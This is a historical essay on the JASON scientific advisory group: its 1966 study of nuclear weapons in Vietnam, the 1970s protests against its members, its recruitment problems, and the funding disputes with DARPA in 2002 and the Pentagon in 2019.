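| Guerrilla bases in South Vietnam | Destroy them, including deep tunnels | Ground patrols would have to find the targets first, and fallout could reach Saigon or Cambodia |
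| Bridges and airfields | Destroy them more reliably than ordinary bombs | New guided bombs might be almost as good against bridges |
| Forest trails | Block them with fallen trees | Workers could reopen most of them in about a month |

The difficulty in attacking troops was finding them. In some war games, each nuclear strike had caused about 100 casualties, but only because the enemy fought in the open with tanks and artillery. In one army exercise, the crew of a fast observation plane flew over a set of military targets eight times without finding any.

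The mountain passes seemed a better target for nuclear weapons, since fallen trees could block a trail for miles. But the JASON scientists noted that "a tree can only be blown down once". They guessed that one man could clear ten feet of trail a day, so 50,000 men could clear about 2,800 miles in thirty days. Rolling Thunder, the bombing campaign against North Vietnam's supply lines, would also need far too many nuclear weapons. Each could replace about 12 ordinary attack flights, so a fully nuclear campaign would use about 3,000 a year.

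*Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* gave almost as much attention to what would happen if the Soviet Union or China supplied such weapons to the other side. American forces were crowded into 14 bases, which were much better targets than anything the enemy offered. A large coordinated attack could practically end the American ability to fight in Vietnam, and even a few weapons would cause very heavy casualties. The report concluded that the United States would gain no decisive advantage if only it used nuclear weapons, and would suffer badly if the enemy responded with its own. It also warned that guerrillas elsewhere might acquire the weapons. According to excerpts in the Nautilus Institute's *Key Quotes from Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, the report predicted that the political effects of using them first would be "uniformly bad" and possibly catastrophic.

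The report's effect is much harder to establish than the barrier study's. Levi writes in *JASON’s Tactical Lessons* that the government shelved the nuclear option after the physicists' report, though he concedes that nobody knows how seriously it had considered the option. The best evidence for an effect comes from Deitchman, who heard the authors brief the other scientists at the end of the 1966 summer session. When he returned to work at the Pentagon that autumn, the talk of nuclear weapons had stopped, and he inferred that McNamara had read the study and ended the discussion.

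But he could not remember McNamara ever mentioning the subject, and some officials still discussed using nuclear weapons. On February 1, 1968, during the siege of Khe Sanh, Wheeler asked Sharp to have planners look at nuclear options in case they became necessary. Dyson remembered no official reaction to the report, and Weinberg never learned whether it had any effect. The authors noted that most military experts already thought the weapons would not be worth the political damage. A president who shared that view would not have needed JASON to dissuade him. The study did give officials detailed military arguments against a suggestion like Taylor's, but there is no record that anyone used those arguments.

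## What did the protesters of the 1970s charge, and how did Jasons answer?

In June 1971 *The New York Times* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, and the public learned that prominent university physicists had secretly helped plan part of the war in Vietnam. Antiwar groups had found out about JASON a year earlier, although Ienna and Turchetti (2023) write in *JASON in Europe* that until the Papers appeared, the name Jason had apparently referred only to the Greek hero. In 1970 the Student Mobilization Committee published secret minutes of a 1967 JASON meeting on fighting rebels in Thailand, and the North American Congress on Latin America, a left-wing research group, published a list of 43 members. The Pentagon Papers gave these groups stronger evidence, an official history that connected the physicists to weapons then in use.

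### The protests of 1972

Five physicists at Columbia University belonged to JASON, including Garwin, Henry Foley and Malvin Ruderman. The magazine *Physics Today* reported in October 1972 that protesters had picketed the physics building every Wednesday since March. They came from Scientists and Engineers for Social and Political Action (SESPA), a radical group that published the magazine *Science for the People*. On April 24 they and professors from about twenty colleges began a four-day occupation of the building. In June protesters picketed Ruderman's apartment house, and in August they held a 24-hour vigil at Foley's. Foley said he then received a couple of poison-pen letters.

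On June 13 Gell-Mann, who had won a Nobel Prize in 1969, came to the Collège de France in Paris to lecture on quarks. An antiwar group from the university at Orsay read out a leaflet about JASON and asked him whether he would condemn the bombing of North Vietnam's dikes. He answered, "I am not free to answer." *European Confrontation Spoils Jason’s Summer Vacation* (Weinrub, 1972) reprints two accounts of what followed. A later version of the leaflet says that scientific workers ushered him into the street, while a report from *Le Monde* says that he left the hall after 19 minutes and spoke to a much smaller audience in another room. According to Physics Today, he gave his lecture, and administrators escorted him out when the protesters returned the next day. Most likely he gave the first lecture in the other room and could not give the second, since one of the group's posters dates his expulsion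 to June 14.

Drell had similar trouble in July. At the University of Rome he agreed to talk about JASON for ten minutes, and the protesters left, but a larger group came back with a bullhorn and he gave up his lecture. Three weeks later he was due to teach at a summer school in Cargèse, Corsica, where 20 of the 30 students had signed a declaration against JASON. Weinrub writes that Drell refused to discuss the group. Physics Today says that he refused to denounce it but offered to discuss it at any time after his first physics lecture. In their own statement, the students objected to his lecturing before the discussion, which supports the Physics Today account. Drell asked people to stand if they wanted him to begin. About five did, and the director closed the school a week early.

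In August about sixty people, nearly all the participants at a summer school on the history of physics in Varenna, Italy, signed a statement condemning scientists who had willingly taken part in the war. It named JASON and called for an end to the bombing and a complete American withdrawal. The signers included the presidents of the European and Italian physical societies. When activists circulated the statement in September at a conference on high-energy physics in Batavia, Illinois, only 21 of more than 700 people signed, most of them Europeans.

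Weinrub wondered whether American physicists were afraid to criticize JASON's eminent members. American physicists did not generally support the war. In a survey described in Physics Today, 67 percent of American physics faculty wanted the United States to withdraw immediately or reduce its involvement, and only 31 percent approved of classified weapons research on campus. Many probably opposed the war but did not want to condemn colleagues for advising on it. The Varenna participants were also an unusually receptive group, because they had spent their time there debating how society uses science.

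The largest confrontation came in Trieste, Italy, at a September meeting for the physicist Paul Dirac's seventieth birthday. About 300 people denounced Wigner, Wheeler, Townes, Weinberg and Elliott Montroll as war criminals. Wigner replied that he was flattered. According to Brown and colleagues, the meeting moved to a suburb, where 100 riot police held back the protesters. Ienna and Turchetti write that the meeting could not take place, but the first account is more likely, because Brown and colleagues supported the protest and had no reason to play down its success.

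### The charge of complicity

Brown and colleagues made the fullest case against JASON in their Berkeley pamphlet of December 1972. One of them, the physicist Charles Schwartz, took part in the 1962 summer study as a junior Jason and was not invited back, according to the interview summary in *Charles Schwartz* (Aaserud, 1987). The experience may have left him with a grudge, but it also taught him how the members thought. He recalled in the pamphlet that people at IDA assumed the United States was the main force for good in the world, so they never had to ask what their work was for.

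The Berkeley group interviewed several Jasons in the summer of 1972 and sent them draft summaries. Goldberger and Donald Glaser, a Nobel laureate at Berkeley, sent comments, some of which the group used. Watson and Townes replied that the drafts misrepresented them and refused permission to publish, but the group printed the summaries anyway. The accounts of Goldberger and Glaser are therefore better evidence than those of Watson and Townes.

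Brown and colleagues charged that the Jasons had made the war easier to continue. Sensors and aircraft could do some of the work of ground troops, so Nixon could bring soldiers home without giving up his aims. With fewer Americans dying, he would face less pressure at home to make peace, while people in Indochina continued to die. The sensors also could not distinguish soldiers from farmers, so the air strikes they triggered might kill either.

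This argument does not depend on whether the barrier stopped supplies, because the barrier could fail at that and still help the government keep fighting. The record supports part of it, since the military did use the scientists' sensors to choose targets in Laos. But the bombing began before the barrier did, and although the sensors helped Nixon's policy, he could have withdrawn troops and relied on air power without them.

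Some of the other accusations were reckless. The Orsay leaflet said Gell-Mann spent his vacations working out how to wound or kill as many civilians as possible, but the barrier plan targeted soldiers and trucks, not civilians. The leaflet also noted that Townes had won his Nobel Prize for work on the laser, and added that nobody knew he had *not* encouraged laser-guided bombs.

Bethe tried to correct such errors in a letter to the physicists at Trieste, saying that JASON had never worked on plastic fragmentation bombs. Daniel Schiff, a French physicist, asked whether this mattered when the scientists had recommended steel ones. He compared it to distinguishing among the chemists who advised the Nazis by which gas they had recommended. Schiff was right that the material made little moral difference. But the Nazis used gas to murder prisoners, while the scientists had proposed weapons against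 a supply route and hoped these would replace the bombing of North Vietnam.

The pamphlet's criticism of how the Jasons reasoned is harder to answer. Brown and colleagues pointed out that the scientists had opposed the bombing because it did not work, not because it killed people. They thought the Jasons had accepted the Pentagon's aims in order to be heard, and discussed only how to suppress guerrillas, never whether to. In one disturbing example, the Thailand minutes record Gell-Mann asking whether the group could find out what effect "increasing police density or ear cutting, or other negatives" had on villagers' attitudes. He was not recommending mutilation, and somebody else wrote the minutes. But the question makes cutting off ears one more variable to measure, which is the way of thinking the protesters objected to.

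Foley and Ruderman defended JASON in a full-page advertisement in Columbia's student newspaper on April 28. The advertisement survives in quotations by their opponents in Science for the People's *Hasten, Jason, Guard the Nation* (1972). According to them, the two professors implied that JASON had studied the war only in 1966. The opponents answered with IDA's annual reports, which described continuing work on counterinsurgency and Vietnam. They were right that the work was not limited to 1966. Kendall told Aaserud that JASON had sponsored a study of counterinsurgency in 1963, and McNamara commissioned a second study of the bombing in 1967.

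### Did the Jasons restrain the war from inside?

Goldberger told the Berkeley group that by 1966 he considered the American role in Vietnam completely immoral and was looking for a realistic way to end it. He hoped the barrier would replace the bombing and greatly reduce civilian deaths. He thought American troops could then withdraw or retreat to the populated areas, and the war might shrink until newspapers reported it on page 34. He later wrote that he blamed the military for adding the barrier to the bombing instead of replacing the bombing with it.

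His account fits what the scientists wrote in 1966, when they had nothing to gain from appearing to oppose the war. It answers the accusation that they wanted to help destroy Vietnam, but it does not excuse their poor political judgment in offering a weapon without any say in how the Pentagon would use it. Glaser, who had worked on the bombing study, came to think the whole thing was "a con job" in which the government used the scientists' technical skills and ignored their conclusions. Kendall disagreed. He told Aaserud that nobody involved had any reason to be ashamed and that he would do it again in similar circumstances. He added that he would have quit somewhat earlier if he had known the government would disregard the advice.

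At least one Jason said the group had objected to the war itself. In a 1986 interview quoted by Ienna and Turchetti, Harold Lewis, a later chairman, recalled being told to go as high in the Defense Department as he could and say that JASON wanted the war stopped. He met an official one level below the secretary and explained "why the war was a dumb idea". If he remembered correctly, the Jasons broke their own rule against advising on policy, and Brown and colleagues were wrong to think the Jasons had questioned only the methods used in the war. But the protesters could not have known about a private conversation, and it had no visible effect.

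Other members pointed to their work against nuclear war. Late in 1972 the French physicist Jean-Marc Lévy-Leblond, the Italian physicist Marcello Cini and three colleagues wrote an open letter to Physics Today. They argued that contributions to arms control did not excuse recommending cluster bombs, and that the Jasons' influence on American policy was an illusion. Drell dismissed the letter as a demand for "political and moral purification". Dyson thought it deserved a reasoned answer, and replied that his own part had been limited to advising against tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam and that he was proud of that advice.

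Dyson's defense is convincing for Dyson himself, who privately called the aims of the barrier study illusory. It is less convincing for JASON as a whole, because nobody has shown that his report changed a decision, whereas the barrier scientists' equipment went into use. The astronomer Edwin Salpeter, who had recently left JASON, made a more modest case, writing that working with the military was always a dilemma for a scientist devoted to peace and that the Jasons had given their advice in the hope of avoiding nuclear war.

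### Advising an elected government

Drell faced the Berkeley protesters after a physics lecture there on October 2, 1972. He said that people with any confidence in their government had to do something to help it, and that the country needed critics both inside and outside the government. He said he would do anything "within reason" to support Nixon as president, such as help with SALT, the arms limitation talks with the Soviet Union. A questioner asked whether this meant he would kill Vietnamese. Drell answered, "Oh, Charley, why don't you debate someone else?", apparently speaking to Schwartz, whom he had brought to Stanford in 1956.

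Drell had publicly contradicted the Pentagon over missile defense, which showed that he meant the words "within reason." But a president's authority to set policy does not oblige every professor to help carry it out, even though the president was elected. Congress is elected too, and it could not always find out what the scientists were advising. It had agreed to close the Pentagon's sensor organization, but the scientific advisers then persuaded officials to keep it, and Representative Whitten had to ask a general who those advisers were.

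Foley and Ruderman argued that military research would go on without JASON, and Glaser argued that smart scientists make better weapons than dumb ones. Brown and colleagues replied that better weapons do no good if the government uses them for a bad purpose. The Columbia protesters added that Pentagon officials called academic scientists vital, so scientists could put real pressure on the Pentagon by refusing to help. The resignations of Kistiakowsky and Kendall from the Pentagon's advisory group did not stop the sensor program, but by then the equipment existed. A refusal by all 47 scientists in 1966 might have delayed the program but probably would not have prevented it, because McNamara already wanted a barrier.

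The European protesters had a different idea of how physicists could influence a war. In 1966 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell set up an unofficial tribunal on American conduct in Vietnam, and Cini and the French physicist Jean-Pierre Vigier investigated the weapons for it. Vigier found that certain fragmentation bombs could not destroy concrete or steel and were mainly designed to kill people. The American government denied using cluster bombs at all. The tribunal convicted the United States of genocide, but its verdict was hardly impartial, because its organizers had campaigned against the war. Still, anyone could check Vigier's account of how the bombs worked, unlike the claims in a secret JASON report.

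Lewis Branscomb, a physicist who joined JASON in the early 1960s, said in *Lewis Branscomb* (Aaserud, 1986) that nobody could influence national security policy without having had a clearance, and that most of the senior academic experts on arms control had learned about weapons through JASON. The claim about clearances is too broad, since Vigier exposed something the government wanted to hide, and outsiders can examine a bomb that has already fallen. It is more convincing for missile defense, where the Senate listened to critics because they had studied secret designs for weapons not yet built, which outsiders could not examine.

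### Secrecy, names and academic freedom

Several Jasons told the Berkeley group that they followed their own consciences in deciding whether to work for the government. Brown and colleagues thought this arrogant, because other people's lives would depend on the results. They also argued that people form their consciences partly by listening to others, and that the Jasons' colleagues could not challenge work that was kept secret from them. In their view, students also needed to know who was paying a professor in order to judge what he taught. In their pamphlet, they also asked why universities that had banned secret military research on campus let their professors do it as consultants.

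Townes warned the group that publishing its summary of his views would raise questions of academic freedom and libel. When the group asked him to identify the errors, he repeated his objection without giving an example. Brown and colleagues replied that academic freedom was meant to protect unpopular scholars from the powerful, and that he was using it to protect a privilege.

Academic freedom protects a professor who advises a government that his colleagues detest. But it gives him no right to hide that he does so, and a university could require professors to name their outside employers without asking for military secrets. Academic freedom also protected Gell-Mann's lecture on quarks. The protesters could have questioned him, picketed the building or stayed away, but they had no good reason to keep other people from hearing him. The French physicist Alfred Kastler asked the Orsay group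 whether it would also oppose a meeting with Andrei Sakharov, who had helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later campaigned for arms control. If the protesters answered that Sakharov had changed his position, they would be demanding a political declaration before a physicist could speak about physics.

In September 1972 Schwartz asked Lewis for a current list of JASON members. Lewis refused, writing that one family had received anonymous phone calls threatening the children's lives. He held SESPA partly responsible for giving such harassment legitimacy. Schwartz and Martin Brown replied that they did not advocate threats, but called it absurd to compare the acts of "a few frustrated and powerless people" with the killing of millions in Asia.

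Schwartz and Brown had a good argument for publishing the names of people who advised the government, since voters cannot hold an unknown adviser to account. Their answer about the children was poor, because the scale of the war did not make the threats any less serious to that family. Lewis had also warned them that the 1970 list had only modestly more correct names than incorrect ones. They removed four names, added two and printed the resulting 41 by university, with a suggestion that readers confront the Jasons on their own campuses. The list still included Treiman, who had left in 1968, and Branscomb. Lewis could have prevented some of these mistakes by correcting the list, but Schwartz and Brown knew it was unreliable when they published it.

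### Who left, and the move from IDA

Lewis's remark suggests that many people had left JASON by 1972, but not necessarily because of the war. Branscomb left when he became director of the National Bureau of Standards and no longer had time. Glaser stopped taking part after 1966 but did not formally resign, because he wanted to keep his clearance in case he returned to government work. Goldberger spent his last full summer with the group in 1967 but remained an adviser to its steering committee. He said in 1972 that he and many others would probably return to Washington if George McGovern, the antiwar candidate, defeated Nixon. Some of these men objected to a particular president rather than to secret advice.

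Protesters continued to target those who stayed. Coolidge (1974), in *NAM Protests War Research Seminar*, reports that about 40 people demonstrated at Harvard in December 1974 after a lecture by Garwin. Coolidge describes Garwin as a member of the Jason division of IDA, although JASON had left IDA the year before.

Kendall stayed in JASON until it moved to the Stanford Research Institute. He told Aaserud that he was no longer a member by the time the group re-formed there, so the move may have been an occasion for others to leave too. Kendall did not say why JASON moved. Students at Princeton had demonstrated as early as 1967 against IDA, whose name made its connection with the Pentagon obvious, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the protests caused the move. In the 1980s JASON moved again, to the MITRE Corporation. Under both contractors its members continued to do secret work for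 the Pentagon while teaching at universities, which the protesters had wanted to stop.

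## Why has JASON found it hard to renew its membership?

When JASON left IDA in 1973, its founders were about fifty, and it had recruited few people to succeed them. Norman Kroll, a theoretical physicist and early member who was 38 in 1960, recalls in *Interview of Norman Kroll* (Aaserud, 1986) that JASON at first took no new members and began looking for them only when the founders noticed they were aging. He exaggerated slightly, since Panofsky joined in 1965 and Garwin in 1966, but Palladium also reports that the group had added only a few people by the time the Vietnam protests drove others away.

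### Friends and colleagues

The founders had invited their friends, which worked well because American physics was small. Many of the leading physicists had attended the same few graduate schools, taught at the same few universities and worked together during the war. They had argued with one another for years and knew how their colleagues thought, which is hard to learn from a résumé. The founders could therefore take a chance on people with unusual backgrounds. Dyson had never earned a doctorate, and Christofilos had designed particle accelerators in his spare time while working for an elevator maintenance company in Greece. According to Palladium, seven of the first members later won Nobel Prizes.

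But people's friends tend to be about their own age. Younger scientists could come in through senior colleagues, as Blankenbecler did through his university work with Goldberger, according to Aaserud, but too few did. In about 1963 IDA tried a separate program, Junior JASON, which brought promising assistant professors to Washington for a summer, but it ran only once or twice. Kroll suspected that it failed because young academics were already turning against the government over Vietnam. One participant, Charles Schwartz, later helped publish the names of JASON's members.

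JASON's usual method of inviting members' acquaintances for a summer worked better. From about the mid-1970s, newcomers received a three-year appointment if both sides were happy after the summer, and could then become regular members. The group also asked some people to leave, usually because they produced too little. Still, Kroll told Aaserud that young people were hard to keep and that about as many disliked the work as liked it.

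If nobody joins or leaves a group, its average age rises by one year every year. Kroll thought JASON's had risen more slowly than that. Members joked that the name stood for "Junior Achiever, Somewhat Older Now". According to an announcement of a talk by Finkbeiner, there have been roughly 100 Jasons over the group's history. If that total runs to 2006, when her book about them appeared, about 80 people joined in the 46 years after the founding, or fewer than two a year.

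By 2002, members moved at 65 to a less active role as senior advisers (Puzzanghera, 2002, *Pentagon alienating elite science advisers*). This made room for younger people while keeping the older members' experience. Kroll had left altogether in about 1981, after 21 years, because he no longer had the energy to do so many things and did not want to spend that part of his life on research he could not publish.

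### New fields

By the early 1970s ARPA, JASON's first sponsor, had expanded beyond theoretical physics into materials and computer science, ahead of JASON itself. Finkbeiner writes that JASON started adding non-physicists "after some acrimony". New sponsors, including NASA, the Central Intelligence Agency and the Department of Energy, wanted studies of topics such as climate change and pollution from supersonic aircraft, and the navy asked about the waves that submarines leave inside the ocean. The oceanographer Walter Munk had belonged since the early years, but by the end of the 1980s the members also included other oceanographers, computer scientists, astronomers, geoscientists, mathematicians, materials scientists and engineers.

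Biologists were harder to bring in. Kroll said in 1986 that electrical and computer engineers fitted in well but that attempts to involve biologists had failed. JASON tried again in the 1990s and succeeded, this time holding training sessions for physicists and biologists in which physicists learned to sequence DNA. Steven Block, a Jason who taught applied physics and biology at Stanford, told Puzzanghera that the group had produced ten reports on biological subjects between 1997 and 2001. The training probably helped, as did the sponsors' growing concern about biological weapons, which gave biologists much more to do than they would have had in the early 1980s.

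Palladium argues that JASON became less cohesive and less elite as it widened its membership, and that cliques formed. The need for joint training suggests that members had lost some of the language the early theorists shared. But physicists alone could not have judged whether someone might engineer a deadlier microbe. In 2011 agencies were asking for more studies than JASON could accept, so any decline in the group did not seem to deter them.

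Physicists remained the largest group. In 2002 nearly 40 percent of the members had doctorates in fields other than physics. By 2011 only half were physicists, and this was still about the same in 2019.

### The admission of women

JASON had no women for its first 23 years, until Claire Max joined. Physics had few women, and the men who ran JASON recruited people they already worked with.

Women made up about 10 percent of JASON's members in both 2002 and 2011, or three or four people in a group of 30 to 40. The share of non-physicists rose over those nine years, so recruiting from more fields does not seem to have done much to raise the share of women. But nine of the 23 people who joined between 2010 and 2019 were women. Ellen Williams, a senior member who specializes in chemistry and nanotechnology, rose from vice chair to chair in 2019.

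Because JASON's membership turns over slowly, recruiting more women takes years to change the makeup of the whole group. At a rate of 23 new members in ten years, replacing all the members of a group of 40 takes about 17 years. Women made up an average of 39 percent of new members over the decade. Even if JASON had recruited them at that rate from 2010 onward, their share of the whole membership might not reach 39 percent until the late 2020s.

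### The sticking coefficient

In 2011, Finkbeiner said JASON's biggest challenge was getting members to keep coming back. The Jasons call how reliably members return the "sticking coefficient," a term from surface physics for the fraction of atoms that stay on a surface after hitting it.

The six-week session had always suited theorists better than experimentalists such as Fitch. When JASON added biologists, chemists and materials scientists, it took in many more people who had laboratories to run and so found it hard to stay for the whole session. The early sessions also relied on members bringing their wives and children for the summer, which is harder when both parents have careers.

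Some members therefore come to La Jolla for only four days a week. Others come every second summer, or only for the studies that interest them. The group loses time together as well as hours of work. If each member attends half the days and chooses them independently, JASON still gets half the usual amount of work, but any two members are there together on only a quarter of the days. Members can reduce this loss by agreeing on the same weeks, though this is difficult when each works on several studies with different people.

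The Jasons need time together because their arguments with each other take the place of peer review. One member told Finkbeiner that the work "can't be done casually". A member who leaves early may miss an objection that would have changed the answer, or may not be there to raise it.

Absences also leave more work for study leaders. Kroll described these leaders as frantic even in the group's earlier decades, because members signed up for several projects and then spent their days in briefings. The leaders worried that they would have to write the reports themselves, and they often had to.

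### The break with DARPA

In 2001 DARPA's new director, Anthony Tether, tried to change JASON's membership. According to Panofsky, incoming directors had generally resented JASON's independence, but each had come to think its work was worth the nuisance. Late that year DARPA insisted that JASON admit three people the agency had chosen.

The Jasons who spoke to Puzzanghera would not name the candidates. They said two were Silicon Valley executives, one from an internet-related company and the other from a computer firm, and the third was an engineer from the Washington area. Panofsky describes the three as two nonacademics and one academic, so the engineer was probably a professor. Palladium seems mistaken in saying that all three came from the technology industry.

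JASON answered that the candidates did not meet its standards. It expected members to have made significant contributions to research, hold tenure at a research university and commit to a long summer session. Roy Schwitters, a physicist who later led JASON, summed up DARPA's position as "take it or leave" in Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002). JASON refused the three candidates, and DARPA canceled the group's contract.

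DARPA had been paying $1.5 million a year, a little under half of JASON's budget of about $3.5 million. Most of the rest was at risk too, because other agencies paid for their studies through the DARPA contract.

Tether declined to discuss the dispute, and DARPA's spokeswoman, Jan Walker, would not comment on the three candidates. She said the agency had ended its support because military technology had moved toward computing after the Cold War, while the Jasons "chose not to lose their physics orientation". Schwitters called this explanation nonsense.

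The agency's own paperwork partly supports him. The Department of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (February 2002) describes JASON's membership as "carefully balanced" and lists information sciences and biology among its fields. It also says the group studied advanced computing and battlefield information systems in 2001. The same page shows JASON's funding dropping to zero for 2003. Officials may have copied the description from an earlier year, but they could hardly have thought that JASON worked only on physics.

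DARPA still had a reasonable complaint. JASON's money came from a budget for computing and communications research, for which the agency was requesting $425 million in 2003. An official responsible for that budget might well want more computing experts than JASON could offer, since about 60 percent of its members were still physicists.

Several Jasons believed that DARPA wanted some control over their agenda, and congressional staff told Physics Today that many people on Capitol Hill saw a political motive. JASON's findings on missile defense and nuclear testing were awkward for the Bush administration. But the president's own science adviser, John Marburger, publicly praised the group during the dispute, and another part of the Pentagon soon rescued it. It seems more likely that DARPA's new director wanted more control over a group he paid for than that the administration was campaigning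 against it.

JASON's supporters in Congress and the Pentagon acted quickly. On March 26, 2002, Representative Rush Holt of New Jersey wrote to leaders of the House committees that dealt with defense, warning that JASON's advice would lose its objectivity if the Defense Department chose the group's members. The American Institute of Physics printed his letter in *Rep. Holt Expresses Concern Over DOD Decision to Disband JASON* (2002). The office of the secretary of defense asked the research and engineering office, which oversees DARPA, to consider whether JASON was worth keeping.

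That office decided that it was, and on May 10 JASON signed a new contract with it, worth $3.3 million and running to the end of the year, according to Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002). The summer session began in mid-June as usual, with about 15 studies to do. Steven Koonin, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology who chaired the group, said the dispute had delayed some work on counterterrorism, less than a year after the September 11 attacks.

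### Independence and breadth

JASON was right to refuse to let a sponsor appoint its members. DARPA's three appointees could not have controlled a group of about 50, but they would have owed their places to the agency whose programs they were judging. DARPA could also have asked for more places the next year, and other agencies could have asked to appoint members too. If DARPA wanted advice from people it trusted, it could appoint its own advisory board.

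The group's defense of its standards is less convincing. Nobody outside can judge the three candidates, because neither side named them. The tenure requirement would also have excluded some of JASON's own members when they joined. Garwin worked for IBM and Max for Livermore. Kroll said that Robert LeLevier, a technical consultant who had never held an academic post, had always been central to the group. A rule that favored professors excluded relatively few of the best people in physics, but more in computing, where companies did much of the leading work.

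Companies and their executives, as well as JASON itself, could be obstacles to recruiting from industry. Kroll told Aaserud that IBM was unusual in letting an employee take part, and that nobody came from Bell Labs, whose scientists worked on very similar problems. A company may not want to lose a valuable researcher for six weeks, and an executive may not want to go.

A sponsor can ask for a kind of expertise without choosing the person. In 2011 Joyce planned to move toward this by asking agencies which fields they needed most. But members who know little about a field would have trouble recognizing its best people, and they probably have few friends in it. To recruit well in that field, they would have to rely on the judgment of scientists outside their own circle, which the founders never had to do.

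It is hard to tell how far JASON has done this in computing, because the group does not publish a list of members. In 2019, *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, an article by the watchdog organization POGO, reported that JASON had about 40 members and that only the chair and vice chair acknowledged belonging. The Florida public radio station WUWF gave a figure of about 60 that year, perhaps counting senior advisers, and said that some members worked in private industry. If so, JASON no longer requires members to hold a university post. Computer scientists have belonged since at least the 1980s, but JASON has not disclosed how many there are today or how many of them work on AI.

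## How has JASON survived the loss of its sponsors?

In 2002 JASON refused DARPA's three candidates for membership. It kept control over who joined but nearly lost its income. Another Pentagon office took over the contract, then dropped it in 2019. Both times, other agencies still wanted JASON's advice but had no other way to commission it.

### One contract for every agency

MITRE manages JASON under an indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contract, which sets the terms and a maximum total for several years but does not itself buy any studies. An agency that wants a study places a task order under this contract. An official told Aftergood that each order is in effect a small contract of its own and that any government agency can place one. The Census Bureau, for example, can get a study without negotiating a separate contract or finding offices where JASON's members can handle secrets.

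The largest order under the 2021 contract pays for running the group, including its meetings, travel and security. Federal Compass' *PROGRAM MANAGEMENT AND LOGISTIC SUPPORT TO THE JASON PROGRAM* lists it at $30.7 million over about five years, or roughly $6 million a year. The other 19 orders listed, placed between June 2021 and July 2022, totaled about $5.5 million. Six of them were for exactly $205,100, apparently a standard price for a study. An agency could buy a study at that price only because the management order was already paying about 30 times as much each year to keep the group running.

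The Pentagon has usually paid that cost. The office that holds the master contract therefore pays for a service that mostly benefits others, and it has little reason to continue if it wants few studies itself. If it stops, every other agency loses its way of ordering studies. MITRE also has little financial reason to keep the group going. *NNSA Deciding What to Pay JASON in New Contract* (Leone, 2019) reports that JASON brought in about $6 million in fiscal year 2017, less than half a percent of MITRE's revenue.

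### The cancellation of 2019

The master contract was due to expire on March 31, 2019. The Pentagon had begun seeking a replacement the previous November, invited bids and planned to announce the winner in mid-March. Instead, on March 28, a contracting officer wrote to MITRE to cancel the competition. Hilton (2019), in *Cancelation of Solicitation number HQ0034-19-R-0011*, explained that the research and engineering office now needed only one study, so a new master contract did "not make economic sense at this time". The Pentagon would extend the old contract long enough to order that study, on electronic warfare (the jamming and protection of radio and radar signals). It would not renew the management order, and it expected the study to take place around Washington rather than in La Jolla.

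JASON could not operate on those terms. Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program* (2019) quoted a person familiar with the group as saying its structure was meant for 10 to 15 studies a year. A single study could not support the usual summer session, and other agencies would have no contract under which to order more. Pentagon spokeswoman Heather Babb said the research office had not terminated its contract with MITRE. This was technically true, because the office only had to let the contract expire, and the management order ran out on April 30.

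The news became public on April 9, when Representative Jim Cooper asked Lisa Gordon-Hagerty about it at a hearing. She ran the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which was then trying to order studies from JASON. She had heard that "something was going on" and had asked her staff to find out more, so the Pentagon had apparently not consulted her.

### Why the Pentagon ended its support

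Babb's full statement, in Defense News' *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract* (2019), officially explained that the research office's needs had changed, that it required only one study, and that ending the contract made "the most economic sense for the department". The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) attributes the decision to Mike Griffin, who headed the office. The office refused to discuss it with Aftergood.

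The possible savings were tiny. The whole JASON contract had cost about $6 million in 2017, and the Pentagon was asking for $104 billion for research and engineering, $9 billion more than the year before. But Griffin might reasonably have objected to paying for a group he did not use. The claim that his office's needs had changed is harder to assess, because the office had spent four months preparing to order several studies. The one study it still wanted, an assessment of electronic warfare, was apparently not its own idea. In a letter of protest, Representative Bill Foster (2019) and other members of Congress wrote that Congress had required it.

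Aftergood suspected a political motive. He speculated in Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019) that JASON's disagreements with government policy had played a role. He also saw a wider trend against independent advice, since the navy had recently closed its research advisory committee. But a coordinated campaign against JASON seems unlikely, because within a month another agency in the same administration offered to rescue it.

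Others doubted that JASON mattered as much as its defenders believed. A former intelligence official told Defense News that they had come across only one JASON study in more than ten years, and that its findings "didn't really represent reality". One study is too few to judge the group by, and secrecy would have kept the official from seeing many others. Loren DeJonge Schulman, a former Pentagon official, thought it worth asking who assigned the studies, whether they were useful and whether policymakers could understand them. JASON could not easily answer because it does not formally track what happens to its work.

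The most likely explanation is that Griffin saw little value in JASON and did not want his office to pay its running costs. But nobody in the office has publicly explained why it changed its plans three days before the contract expired.

### The rescue and the new law

On April 25 the NNSA offered JASON a temporary contract. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies* (2019) reports that the agency signed the eight-month, $5 million contract with MITRE on June 6, without competition. The agency wanted studies of cybersecurity, the detection of nuclear explosions at high altitude, and the aging of plutonium cores.

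Physics World described the NNSA's offer as similar to the old contract except in length, but ExchangeMonitor reported that only the NNSA could use the new contract. Other agencies still got studies in 2019, including one on the security of basic research that FAS lists for the National Science Foundation. The foundation may have used the NNSA's contract or made some other arrangement.

The rescue left JASON financially dependent on the NNSA, whose weapons it reviewed. JASON's earlier findings had helped opponents of a warhead the NNSA wanted to build, and the agency was now paying for both the plutonium study and JASON's running costs. The agency also declined to say whether it would support JASON after January 2020.

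Congress wanted a permanent solution. *Gang of Lawmakers Seeks Answers on JASON Transfer to NNSA* (Leone, 2019) reports that 28 members of the House and Senate, most of them Democrats, signed the letter of protest on May 3. They asked the acting defense secretary for his reasons and for evidence that ordering studies one at a time would save money or produce better work. They also suggested three possible sponsors for JASON: the research office, the NNSA, or the Pentagon's acquisition and sustainment office, which oversees the buying and upkeep of weapons. FAS thought it pointless to force the research office to sponsor a group that did not interest it.

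The House approved a provision that assigned JASON to the acquisition office. The Senate had no such provision, and negotiators agreed on a modified version, which became section 222 of the defense act signed on December 20, 2019. That section directed the Pentagon to arrange for JASON to conduct national security studies. U.S. Congress' *Conference report to Accompany S. 1790* (2019) adds that the negotiators expected one agreement to cover many studies and to be open to other agencies, as before. The act also called for new JASON assessments of electronic warfare and of the W87-1, a planned nuclear warhead, as Defense Daily and FAS reported.

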